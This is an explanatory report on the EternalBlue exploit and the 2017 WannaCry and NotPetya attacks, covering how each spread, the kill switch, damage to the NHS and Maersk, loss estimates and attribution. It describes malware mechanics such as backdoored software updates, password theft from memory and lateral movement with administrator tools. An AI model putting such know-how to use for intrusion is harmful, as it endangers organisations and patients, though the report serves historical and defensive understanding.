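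EternalBlue exploits CVE-2017-0144, as Grossman and Check Point Research state, but some sources, including *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021), give the number as CVE-2017-0145. Much of the confusion probably comes from Microsoft. Its April table of the leaked exploits, reproduced in Windows Report's *Microsoft responds to NSA’s Windows exploits, urges customers to upgrade*, named the bulletin for EternalBlue but gave no CVE number. Microsoft (2017) gave the number as CVE-2017-0145 on the day of the WannaCry attack, and did so again in a June post reproduced by the vulnerability database Vulners. But in its detailed analysis of 16 June, Microsoft assigned CVE-2017-0145 to EternalRomance and wrote that EternalBlue targets a different vulnerability.

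The mistake was easy to make because the catalogue describes 0144 only as an SMB flaw that lets attackers run code by sending crafted messages, distinct from four others with the same name. MS-ISAC, a US centre that shares security information among state and local governments, lists EternalBlue under all six numbers. Administrators didn't need to know which number was right, because the same update fixed all six flaws.

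### The 28 days before WannaCry

Some researchers began studying these flaws before the leak. Analysts at RiskSense examined the March patch shortly after its release because Microsoft rarely fixes several flaws of this kind at once. Attackers could also have noticed that the patch was unusual.

The leak came on Good Friday, when many IT departments had few people at work. Engadget's *'Shadow Brokers' dump of NSA tools includes new Windows exploits (updated)* (2017) quoted the security researcher Matthew Hickey, who expected that within about an hour any attacker could download a simple toolkit for breaking into Windows computers. He was referring to tools such as FuzzBunch, which lets a user enter a target's address and choose an exploit. Another tool in the release, SMBTouch, checks the target's version of Windows and lists which exploits should work, according to Check Point Research.

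In its first advisory on the leak, mnemonic predicted that criminals would use the tools for ransomware within days. It saw this happen on 16 April, two days after the leak. The company did not say which exploits the criminals used or how many victims they had, so this may have been a small operation. WannaCry, a large worm, took 28 days to appear, but other attacks began almost immediately, so administrators had less time than that to install the patch.

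Researchers tried to measure the break-ins by scanning the internet for DoublePulsar. A scanner sends the unused SMB command to a machine, and one value in the reply is different if the backdoor is there. An early scan on 20 April found about 15,000 infected machines. By 25 April, mnemonic was relaying reports of more than 200,000.

Microsoft said at the time that it doubted early reports of more than 10,000 infected machines. The scanners used different methods and covered different parts of the internet, so some of the apparent growth may have come from better scanning. A faulty script could also have counted healthy machines as infected. On the other hand, the scans missed machines behind firewalls, and any machine that had restarted since the break-in would have appeared clean. It's unclear how accurate the figure of 200,000 was. But even 15,000 machines reachable from the internet would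 be a lot for attackers to have broken into five weeks after the patch.

One group of criminals used the tools to install Adylkuzz, a program that quietly made infected computers generate the cryptocurrency Monero for the group. The security company Proofpoint discovered it after connecting an unpatched machine to the internet, expecting WannaCry to infect it. Adylkuzz infected it first, within 20 minutes. According to Proofpoint, the campaign began by 2 May and possibly as early as 24 April, ten days after the leak.

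Adylkuzz's operators scanned the internet from rented servers, broke into machines with EternalBlue and used DoublePulsar to load the mining program, which did not spread by itself as a worm does. The program then blocked SMB traffic so that rival attackers could not get in the same way. Proofpoint thought this might have limited WannaCry's spread. Victims noticed little except slow computers and missing shared folders, which helps explain why the campaign ran for at least ten days before anybody reported it.

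Programmers were also writing ports of the exploit, versions that ran without FuzzBunch. FuzzBunch suited a person choosing one target at a time, but a worm has to carry its exploit and use it automatically. Vumetric's *CVE-2017-0143* shows that Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, listed a port for 64-bit Windows on 10 May, two days before WannaCry. RiskSense wrote another for Metasploit, a program that security professionals use to test their own networks. This port left out DoublePulsar and loaded Metasploit's own code directly. Such ports help administrators check whether their machines are vulnerable, but criminals can download them too.

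### How much skill the copying required

WannaCry's makers changed EternalBlue very little. Liu took apart a copy of WannaCry, recorded the messages it sent to other machines, and compared them with those sent by the Metasploit and Exploit-DB versions of the exploit. The messages were nearly the same and came in almost the same order. WannaCry stored most of them ready-made and copied them into place before sending them. Liu also examined NotPetya, whose makers had encrypted the exploit inside the program. Once decrypted, it was almost identical to the original, whereas WannaCry's was slightly modified.

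The code Liu calls the original is a pair of public ports of EternalBlue, and he did not compare either attack directly with the NSA's own program. He also left the details of the NotPetya analysis out of the paper for lack of space, so readers cannot check that part. His finding about WannaCry does have independent support. Microsoft's *Exploring the crypt* (2017) concluded that WannaCry's makers had "directly borrowed exploit code" from EternalBlue and DoublePulsar, though they adjusted the DoublePulsar code to install the ransomware on both 32-bit and 64-bit machines.

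Someone who copies finished messages doesn't need to understand why the server miscalculates the size of a list, or how to arrange its memory so that the right block comes after the buffer. WannaCry's makers still had to write the part that searched for new targets, attach their ransomware and make everything run unattended. That required a competent programmer, but far less skill than finding three bugs in Windows and combining them into a working exploit. Breaking into a single machine with FuzzBunch took even less skill, because the user only had to follow the program's prompts.

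Attackers who copied EternalBlue also inherited its weaknesses. WannaCry's version was designed to work only on unpatched machines running Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 or earlier systems. To infect Windows 10, its makers would have had to understand the exploit well enough to replace the parts that newer versions of Windows blocked, as RiskSense's researchers did.

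## WannaCry, May 2017

The makers of WannaCry had working ransomware before they had EternalBlue. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement against one of the alleged makers, they first attacked victims with it in February 2017 and used a second version in March and April. Both versions used stolen login details to spread, could do so only inside networks the attackers had already broken into, and affected relatively few victims. The third version, which appeared on 12 May, was nearly the same program with EternalBlue added, and it infected hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. Comparing it with the earlier versions is about as close as the case comes to an experiment on how much difference the leaked exploit made.

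### One infection, step by step

If WannaCry reaches the hospital's unpatched file server, it first tries to contact a web address made up of 41 apparently random characters and ".com". If a server answers, WannaCry stops without encrypting files or spreading. Otherwise, it carries on. Nobody had registered the address before the attack, so at first nothing answered.

WannaCry then installs a background service. Microsoft found it under the name "Microsoft Security Center (2.0) Service", which makes it look like part of Windows. The service spreads WannaCry to other machines, which it looks for in two ways. It reads the server's network settings to learn which addresses belong to the local network, then tries each in turn, so it reaches every ward PC that is switched on. It also tries random internet addresses, and when one answers, it tries the neighbouring addresses too, because they may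 belong to the same organisation. Whenever it finds a machine open to EternalBlue, it breaks in and installs a copy of WannaCry, which starts by checking the web address again.

Meanwhile, the ransomware part searches the server's disks for well over a hundred types of file, including documents, photos, databases and backups. It encrypts them and adds ".WNCRY" to their names. It also deletes the copies Windows keeps for restoring earlier versions of files and turns off automatic recovery, so the hospital needs a backup stored somewhere else. Finally, it displays a timer and a demand for $300 in bitcoin, which can be read in 28 languages. The ransom doubles after three days. WannaCry decrypts a few files for free to show that it can.

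Paying the ransom rarely recovered a victim's files. The program could decrypt them if it received the right key, but its makers had no automatic way to tell which victim had sent a $300 payment. Ransomware operators commonly give each victim a separate bitcoin address to identify who has paid, but WannaCry used the same three addresses for everyone. Shields mentions a few reports of victims who recovered their files only after contacting the makers and proving that they had paid. Experts soon advised victims not to pay. By 14 June, victims had made 327 payments worth about $130,000 in total, or roughly one payment for every 900 infected computers.

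A few victims could recover their files without the attackers' help. WannaCry built each key from two large prime numbers, and Windows did not always erase these from memory. A French researcher wrote a tool that searched for them on Windows XP, and a later tool also worked on Windows 7. Both tools required that the victim had not restarted the computer, which many people do soon after a computer misbehaves.

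### From the first infection to the last kill switch

The earliest known infection was in Asia at 8.44 am British time on Friday 12 May. Microsoft could not establish how the worm first got in, but suggested either an email that tricked somebody into running WannaCry or a direct attack on a machine whose file sharing was open to the internet. Later evidence favoured the direct attack.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, was supposed to be on holiday that week. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, written as MalwareTech (2017), he recalled getting up at about 10 am and checking a British website where security staff share news of threats. He saw a few ordinary ransomware reports and went out to lunch. When he came home at about 2.30 pm, the site was flooded with reports from the National Health Service (NHS), according to a passage of his post reproduced in Pixel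 Envy's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Ransomware Attack*.

The NHS was slower to understand what was happening. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found that the first hospitals reported problems in the late morning and that NHS England's emergency team heard of the attack at 1.06 pm. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm but did not decide to lead the response until 6.45 pm. The health department had a plan for cyber attacks but had never tested it locally, so hospitals called anyone they could think of, including the police. Many had lost their email or shut it down as a precaution, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones.

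Hutchins registered the web address at 4.03 pm without planning to stop the worm. Researchers often register addresses that malware tries to contact so that they can count the infected machines that connect. He later said in an interview carried by the news site TechCentral that between 5,000 and 6,000 machines were connecting when the registration took effect, and that 200,000 had connected within an hour. "We didn't know that we'd stopped it," he said. This may explain why the National Audit Office says the kill switch was activated in the evening, after people had worked out what the registration did.

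The switch could not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it did not protect every network. Administrators normally block web addresses that malware uses, but blocking this one would have let WannaCry continue, so Microsoft told them not to. Some organisations route all web traffic through an intermediary called a proxy server. WannaCry could not use a proxy, so its check failed on those networks even though the address now existed. Microsoft advised these organisations to direct the address to any server inside their own network that would answer.

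Nobody outside the group knows why WannaCry contained the check. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) describes two theories. The makers may have wanted to be able to stop the worm if it got out of hand, or to make it harder to study. Researchers run malware in sandboxes, isolated test systems that often answer every web request, even one for an address that doesn't exist. Malware can therefore request a nonexistent address and shut down if it gets an answer, since that suggests it is in a sandbox. If this was the purpose, the makers' mistake was to use one fixed address. Once Hutchins had registered it, WannaCry got an answer on every computer with a direct internet connection and shut down as if it were in a sandbox. Virus Bulletin thought somebody was bound to register the address sooner or later.

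Within a day of the outbreak, Microsoft released free patches for Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows 8, which it no longer supported. It had built these patches in February but had given them only to customers who paid for extended support. Microsoft therefore seems to have had at least a version of the fix by around the time it cancelled its February release, though it may still have been testing the patches for newer systems.

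A new version of WannaCry with a different web address appeared on 14 May, and the researcher Matt Suiche registered that address the same day. Check Point registered a third address on 15 May. A version with no switch appeared a few days later, but by then there were few new infections. On 19 May, reports emerged that other hackers were using a network of hijacked devices to flood the original switch's web address with traffic. If they had knocked it offline, copies of WannaCry would have gone back to encrypting and spreading. On 22 May, Hutchins moved the site to a service that could handle far more traffic.

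### Windows 7 and Windows XP

WannaCry hit the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, the carmaker Renault, the delivery company FedEx and Russia's interior ministry, though the malware's makers had not singled any of them out.

Kaspersky found that about 98 percent of the infected computers ran Windows 7, and fewer than one in a thousand ran Windows XP. Many early commentators had blamed XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Kaspersky's data comes mainly from computers that run its own software, so the exact shares are uncertain, but this limitation could hardly explain such a large gap. Most victims therefore had a version of Windows that the March patch covered.

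Tests help explain why so few XP machines were infected. Kryptos Logic, the security company Hutchins worked for, attacked XP computers with WannaCry's exploit. Either the ransomware failed to load or the computer crashed before the ransomware could encrypt anything. WannaCry ran on XP when the testers started it by hand. Microsoft's emergency patches mostly went to machines that this worm could not reliably infect, but they also protected those machines against anyone with a better version of the exploit. A crash can also do harm if the computer controls a hospital scanner.

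### The NHS in England

The best evidence of WannaCry's effect on its victims comes from the NHS in England. The National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. WannaCry infected 34 of them and locked staff out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption without being infected, often because they had shut down their own systems when no timely instructions came. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 GP practices. Tripwire instead reported 81 affected trusts, and Shields's statement gave 37 infected trusts. The figures of 80 and 34 come from the audit office's revised report of April 2018, published after NHS England found that three of the 37 had not been infected.

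Doctors at infected hospitals could not open patient records or send test results. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS total, and hospitals disconnected other devices to protect them. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, including at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer. That count left out follow-up appointments, so NHS England estimated a total of 19,494 using the normal ratio of follow-ups to first appointments. Nobody recorded how many GP appointments were lost or how many ambulances were diverted.

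On 17 March, three days after Microsoft released the patch, NHS Digital told trusts to install it, and it repeated the instruction on 28 April, after the leak. Yet every infected organisation had Windows machines that were unpatched or unsupported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, and about 5 percent of all NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP. The health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed the instructions. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts and all had failed, but it had no power to make them improve. It thought trusts overestimated how well prepared they were and did not see cyber attacks as a risk to patients.

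Missing patches only partly explain which organisations WannaCry infected. Two days after the attack began, only 44 percent of GP practices had applied the necessary patches, but WannaCry had infected only about 8 percent of practices. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England. NHS England did not think security was worse there, and suggested that the worm had arrived earlier in the day, before Hutchins registered the address. Infected trusts also tended to be large, perhaps because large networks have more unpatched machines. The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership. It said that better firewall management would have protected trusts whether or not they had patched. The worm had travelled over the internet and over N3, the network that linked all NHS sites.

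Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, measured the disruption from hospital records instead of asking trusts to report it. Using daily figures for April to June 2017, they compared the change in activity at infected hospitals during the week of the attack with the change at other hospitals. They attributed only the extra drop at infected hospitals to WannaCry, which excludes any decline common to both groups, such as one caused by the weather. They also adjusted for weekdays, bank holidays and lasting differences between hospitals.

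Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day than they otherwise would have. Emergency admissions fell by 4 percent and planned admissions by 9 percent, almost entirely because there were fewer treatments that did not require an overnight stay. Visits to accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell by 6 percent and were still slightly low the following week. Infected trusts cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. But total activity across all NHS hospitals that week did not differ significantly from normal, partly because other hospitals treated some of the patients that infected ones could not. Those hospitals were also part of the comparison group, so some of the measured drop reflects patients who were treated elsewhere.

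The researchers found no increase in deaths in A&E, which is reassuring but does not rule out deaths caused by WannaCry. Their margin of error was about 0.1 deaths per trust per day, which could hide around 20 extra deaths over a week at the nearly 30 infected trusts in that part of the analysis. They also did not count deaths elsewhere in the hospital, or patients whose cancer diagnosis was delayed. Hospitals reported no harm to patients at the time, but Ghafur and colleagues point out that staff whose computers were down could not use the reporting system.

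### What WannaCry cost

The study valued the infected hospitals' lost activity at £5.9 million, with a plausible range of £3.6 million to £8.2 million. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the total cost to the NHS at £92 million, with £19 million in lost patient care and £73 million in IT work. Digital Health (2018) reported that the department published its estimate only after pressure from members of Parliament, and that NHS England had refused to compile one.

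The £19 million estimate is based on the assumption that the attack disrupted 1 percent of all NHS care for a week. It includes GPs and uninfected trusts, which the £5.9 million leaves out, so the two figures do not contradict each other. The IT figure is weaker because the department had only a few anecdotal reports of actual spending, which it admitted were not enough for a robust estimate. In one of them, Barts Health, a large London trust, put its own losses at about £4.8 million. The department estimated £0.5 million for the week of the attack by assuming that each of the 80 affected trusts needed one extra specialist for five days. For the cleanup in the following weeks, it made an educated guess of £72 million, more than three-quarters of the £92 million total, based on the size of each organisation and how badly the attack had disrupted it.

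The worldwide figure of $4 billion is less reliable still. Cyence, a company that modelled cyber risks for insurers, estimated within days of the outbreak that losses could reach that amount, before most victims knew what they had lost. Other early estimates were in the hundreds of millions. Later writers often reported the $4 billion as the actual loss. Spread over 300,000 computers, it is about $13,000 per machine, which is possible where a factory stopped production but seems high for an average that includes home and small office PCs. In the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, John Demers, a senior US prosecutor, spoke of "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars, and the available evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

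### The case against North Korea

The United States and Britain formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, and North Korea denied responsibility. Most of the public evidence comes from Shields's statement supporting charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who allegedly belonged to the Lazarus Group. US prosecutors filed the charges in June 2018 and made them public that September. Security companies use the name Lazarus Group for the hackers behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

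Shields first argues that the same people made all three versions of WannaCry, which matters because the two early versions left more clues about their makers than the worm did. The versions share most of their code, and investigators found no sign that the source code of the first two was publicly available before the third appeared. Without that source code, an outsider would have struggled to make the improvements in the later versions. The passwords in the three versions follow a pattern ("wcry@123", "wcry@2016", "WNcry@2ol7"). The ransom notes of the second and third versions list "Messi" as their author. Somebody spent 156 minutes editing the earlier note but only four editing the later one, which suggests that they reused the earlier note. Whoever collected the ransoms from these two versions used the same browser configuration and some of the same currency exchanges both times, and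 converted the bitcoin into Monero, which is harder to trace.

He then links the early versions to Lazarus. The February version contained a data table identical to one in malware from the group's other attacks. Investigators found this version on a victim's network with two variants of Destover, a program related to the one used against Sony. In 2016, somebody using North Korean internet addresses connected to a server that later controlled the second version. Any one of these clues could have an innocent explanation or be a deliberate false trail, but a forger would have had to plant several in software that hardly anyone had noticed before May 2017.

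Other clues are weaker. Whoever wrote the ransom notes used a computer with Korean fonts, which millions of South Koreans also have. The computer's clock may have been set to South Korean time, which North Korea had stopped using in 2015.

Shields also describes how the group may have obtained the exploit. RiskSense published its port of EternalBlue on 9 May, and researchers at BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry's makers had probably copied part of it. That would fit Liu's finding that WannaCry and the testing version sent nearly the same messages. If they did copy it, WannaCry's makers turned a public testing tool into a worldwide worm in three days. According to *In Media Res* (2018), a commentary on the charges by the national security blog emptywheel, someone at a North Korean address visited the RiskSense researcher's website repeatedly between 23 April and 12 May.

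The evidence that Lazarus made WannaCry is strong, though no court has tested it. The case against Park himself depends heavily on email accounts that connect him to aliases the group used. Investigators believe he had returned to North Korea by 2014, so a trial is unlikely, and he is still legally presumed innocent. emptywheel also criticised Shields for starting his account of the exploit with Microsoft's March 2017 patch and omitting the Shadow Brokers' offer of files that January. According to the blog, the NSA knew those files included the exploit.

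## NotPetya, June 2017

On the morning of 27 June 2017, a Ukrainian tax program called M.E.Doc began installing NotPetya on its users' computers. About a million businesses, 80 percent of those in Ukraine, used M.E.Doc, according to the Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Even a company that had installed every Windows update could be infected, because the malware came through a program the company trusted. Microsoft (2017) saw it on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and then in 64 other countries. The total number of infected machines must be much higher, since one Danish company, Maersk, had to rebuild about 49,000.

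### The backdoor in M.E.Doc

The attackers reportedly stole a password from an employee of M.E.Doc's maker, Intellect Service, and broke into a server that nobody had updated for four years. The security company ESET (2017) found a backdoor in at least three M.E.Doc updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The attackers had hidden it so well in legitimate code that ESET thought they must have had the program's source code.

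M.E.Doc regularly checks its maker's server for updates. The backdoor added stolen information to these requests and received commands in the replies, so the traffic would look to a firewall like an accounting program contacting its usual server. The stolen information included email passwords and the official registration number of each company that used the program. One of the commands made M.E.Doc save a file, run it and then try to delete it. ESET found that this matched how NotPetya started on the first machines.

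The registration numbers let the attackers see whose computers they controlled, so they could have chosen their victims. Researchers disagree about whether they meant to hit foreign companies. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia wanted to punish firms for doing business in Ukraine, while a study by three Federal Reserve economists describes the damage abroad as inadvertent. NotPetya also hit the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom, which suggests that its makers did not control where it spread. But anyone attacking through Ukraine's most common tax program could expect to reach the local offices of multinational companies.

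The attackers had already used M.E.Doc to send out other ransomware on 18 May, but it infected few machines. ESET guessed that Intellect Service had accidentally disrupted that attack by releasing a clean update the day before, which most customers had already installed.

The first M.E.Doc update with the backdoor came out on the same day that the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The attackers must therefore have broken into M.E.Doc's maker before that day, and their access to Ukrainian companies did not depend on the leak.

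### One unpatched machine among 1,000

If a company had patched 999 of its 1,000 Windows machines, NotPetya could still infect all of them, whereas a worm that relied on EternalBlue alone could infect only the unpatched one.

NotPetya might start on an accountant's PC that runs M.E.Doc. The accountant is an ordinary user, so NotPetya lacks the rights to search the PC's memory for other people's passwords. It tries the accountant's login on the other machines, but the accountant is not an administrator there either. It then tries the leaked exploits, and EternalBlue gives it complete control of the unpatched machine, an old PC that prints labels in the warehouse.

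NotPetya can now look for passwords. It carries a tool that shares code with Mimikatz, a program that the French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote in 2011 to show that Windows did not protect passwords properly. A Windows function called WDigest kept passwords in memory so that users did not have to retype them. It encrypted the passwords but stored the key alongside them, so anyone with full control of the machine could read them. If an IT administrator has logged in to the warehouse PC to fix the printer and the session is still open, NotPetya can steal the administrator's login.

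It uses this login to connect to the other machines and copy itself to a shared folder that Windows reserves for administrators. It starts the copy with PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running programs on other computers, or with WMIC, a similar command built into Windows. IT departments use both for routine work. The MS17-010 patch does not stop this step because NotPetya is no longer using the flaw that the patch fixes. It is using a valid administrator password, which patched machines are designed to accept.

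The same password may work on the network's domain controllers, the servers that check logins and control access. NotPetya also retrieves lists of machines in other parts of the network from these servers, then tries to infect those machines.

How far NotPetya spread would have depended largely on who had used the warehouse PC. Gofman (2017), a security researcher at Microsoft, found in lab tests that NotPetya tried only one stolen login besides that of the current user, apparently the last one in memory. If the last person to log in was a warehouse clerk, the company might have lost only two machines. If M.E.Doc had had administrator rights on the accountant's PC, NotPetya could have stolen passwords there and would not have needed an unpatched machine.

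Brough's *EternalGlue revisited* describes a test in which a company ran a harmless imitation of NotPetya, commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, on its own network. The testers started the program with low privileges on one machine in an isolated engineering network, where it found three unpatched machines and took control of them. Within ten minutes it had spread through the department using stolen logins, and two minutes later it reached the domain controller. When the company stopped the test after 45 minutes, the program had infected all 107 machines.

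In a second test, on the company's main network, the imitation NotPetya took half an hour to find an unpatched computer, in Switzerland. A security setting then slowed it down until it found a badly configured network used by software developers, where it infected more than 200 machines in 15 minutes. The testers had adjusted the imitation beforehand to get past the company's antivirus software, so the second result may overstate what the real NotPetya would have done.

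### Whether passwords or exploits did more

Nobody seems to have published a count of NotPetya infections by method, but several investigators examined how the malware selected its methods. Gofman lists the exploits as an optional last step, used if other methods had failed against a machine. Microsoft found that NotPetya skipped the exploits if certain programs were running. NCC Group warned during the outbreak that even fully patched machines could be infected. It saw NotPetya attack only machines inside the same organisation, whereas WannaCry had also targeted random internet addresses.

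EternalBlue could, however, spread NotPetya through a badly patched network by itself, as a later experiment showed. Nguyen, Alain and colleagues, in *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, released NotPetya on a test network of 50 Windows 7 machines. Its attempts to log in with stolen credentials failed, but EternalBlue infected all 50 machines in about 24 minutes. NotPetya spent most of that time scanning the network and waiting, and the attack itself took about five seconds per machine. The researchers had left every machine unpatched, and the network had no administrators logging in to do routine work and leaving credentials to steal. In a well-patched network, EternalBlue's main use was to get NotPetya the administrator rights it needed to steal passwords.

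Gavin Ashton, who worked in IT security at Maersk during the attack, gave a similar account of his company. In a passage quoted by the Polish security site Sekurak, he wrote that patching "would absolutely have helped" but that the fundamental problem was how Maersk managed privileged access, meaning which accounts had administrator rights and where people used them. He had spent two years pushing for tighter controls.

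The attackers had also worked without the leaked exploits before. ESET reports that between January and March 2017 the same group broke into another Ukrainian software company, reached the networks of several financial institutions and spread ransomware there with stolen Windows logins and PsExec. The group could probably have carried out some version of NotPetya without the Shadow Brokers, though more networks would have stopped the malware from spreading further. The leak contributed much less to NotPetya than to WannaCry, which had infected few victims until its makers added EternalBlue.

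### A wiper with a ransom note

NotPetya looked like a new version of Petya, a ransomware program from 2016. After infecting a computer, it waited 10 to 60 minutes before restarting the machine, which gave the malware time to spread. It then displayed a fake message about checking the disk for errors while it encrypted the index that Windows uses to find files, and finally demanded $300 in bitcoin.

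Ransomware normally encrypts the victim's key so that only the attackers can read it, and displays the result as an ID. The victim sends the ID with the payment, and the attackers use it to recover the key. NotPetya encrypted the key to individual files this way and saved it in a text file on the disk. But according to Kaspersky research reported in ePanorama's *A new Petya-like malware hit*, the ID on the ransom screen was random, so the attackers could not have used it to work out how to unlock the disk. NotPetya also damaged sectors the computer needed to start, and its encryption code contained errors. The email provider soon closed the only address victims could write to.

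The attackers had received less than $10,000 when ePanorama's post appeared. They had hidden a backdoor in another company's software for months, so they could surely have built a working payment system if they had wanted the money. ESET concluded that they wanted to cause damage. The ransom note may have been a disguise, since many people would mistake the attack for another WannaCry.

Some of the data was recoverable in principle. Adam Banks, Maersk's former security chief, said in a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that Microsoft broke the encryption. However, it had to do this separately for each machine, and Maersk had tens of thousands.

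### How Maersk lost and rebuilt its network

Maersk was the world's largest container shipping company and handled nearly a fifth of global shipping capacity. NotPetya entered Maersk's network through a single computer in Odessa that had M.E.Doc installed for filing the company's Ukrainian taxes. Maersk's IT staff had warned about poor patching, outdated systems and too few barriers between parts of the network. They had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but their managers' pay did not depend on it and it never happened.

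Banks was posing for company photographs on the Copenhagen waterfront when the operations centre called to report that parts of the business were logging off. He decided to shut down the whole network. Steinberg and colleagues say the shutdown took about two hours, while Banks remembered six to eight. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

NotPetya paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Cranes could not load or unload ships carrying over 15,000 containers each, lorries queued at the gates, and staff had to find temporary power for refrigerated containers before the food in them spoiled. Maersk also lost its booking system, its main source of shipping revenue. After several days, employees began taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts and writing them on paper.

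Maersk had backups of most of its servers but not of its domain controllers. It had about 150 domain controllers, each with a copy of the same data, so any one could be restored from the others. This worked well against a broken disk or a fire, but NotPetya simultaneously destroyed all the copies it could reach. Without a domain controller, Maersk could not easily rebuild the system of accounts and permissions that everything else depended on. The catalogue of its backups was also on an infected server.

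One domain controller survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Three accounts agree on the power cut but not on where it happened. Steinberg and colleagues, drawing on the journalist Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in WIRED, place it in Ghana, where the office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so a Ghanaian employee took it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain. Banks placed the power cut in Lagos and said that the company jet collected the drive. Another Maersk security chief, Andy Powell, also named Lagos, according to ZeusNews' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, but said the server travelled in a first-class seat on the next flight out. That two Maersk executives named Lagos is good evidence against the better-known Ghana story, though they differ on how the drive travelled.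 Banks thought the controller's survival shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks.

Up to 600 people at a time worked on the rebuilding at a centre in Britain. By Banks's count, 10,000 outsiders helped worldwide, mostly from IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte. Maersk's sales staff also learned to set up PCs. The company installed a fresh copy of Windows on the infected machines rather than cleaning them. It planned to send the files to its offices on USB sticks but could not buy enough sticks in one place, so Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the files over their own networks to local offices, which copied them onto sticks there.

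Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took two to three months. Its shipping volume fell by only 20 percent during the outage because employees did so much by hand. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, which some of its staff thought too low. Banks later put the losses at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Neither figure comes with a breakdown that would explain the difference.

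### What the other victims lost

*Pirates without Borders*, a Federal Reserve study (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), collects the losses that eight listed companies reported to investors or the press.

| Company | Reported loss | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Production, research and sales, including vaccines |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | TNT Express, its European business |
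| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Ports and bookings |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Deliveries and sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance (software) | $92 million | Dictation services for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Email and production |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Limited, because its systems were not fully integrated |

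Merck's figure covers only 2017. Steinberg and colleagues put the company's losses at $870 million, which presumably includes later costs. Six weeks after the attack, TNT's customers still faced delays and its staff were doing much of the work by hand.

The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Greenberg reported in WIRED. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, repeated it. Steinberg and colleagues cite it without saying how it was calculated. The losses in the table add up to only $1.8 billion, so most of the rest would have to come from companies that published nothing, from Ukraine, or from indirect losses. The Ukrainian businessman Oleksandr Kardakov put his country's losses at more than $400 million, a figure smaller than Merck's losses alone. The $10 billion estimate may be about right, but the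 public evidence cannot confirm it.

### Losses passed on to customers

A factory that shipped with Maersk could lose money even if NotPetya never infected its computers. Crosignani and colleagues used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of eight companies that NotPetya had hit. They compared the change in each customer's profits after the attack with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from any of the eight. If two American makers of medical equipment differ mainly in that one ships with Maersk and the other with a competitor, comparing their changes in profit gives a reasonable measure of what the attack cost Maersk's customer. The customer's own computer security should not affect the result, because NotPetya had hit its supplier.

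Customers' annual operating profits, measured as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about a quarter of the typical firm's profits. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected company's industry had no measurable loss, while those with four or fewer lost 2.9 points. The study found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

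Most of the customers were able to absorb the loss by spending cash reserves and drawing on bank credit, at higher interest rates, without cutting jobs or investment. In the six months after the attack, they took on 13 to 15 percent more new suppliers than similar firms, and the following year they were more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them.

The study's best-known result is that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies NotPetya hit directly. The evidence for this figure is much weaker than the evidence that customers lost money. In the study's published averages, 1.3 percent of the customers' profits comes to $7.3 billion, but the measured drop was 1.3 percent of their assets, which is far more. Applying that drop to all their assets would give an implausible loss of over $100 billion a year. A few enormous firms own most of those assets, and the study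 does not show that they suffered in proportion to their size. Customers may well have lost more than the direct victims, but the evidence does not establish that they lost four times as much.

### Russia's role and the insurance cases

In February 2018 the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia. Meyer (2018) reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* that the White House warned of "international consequences" and the British Foreign Office spoke of a new era of warfare. On 15 October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. The charges also covered other operations, including an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics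 (Geller, 2020). The accused lived in Russia, so a trial is unlikely.

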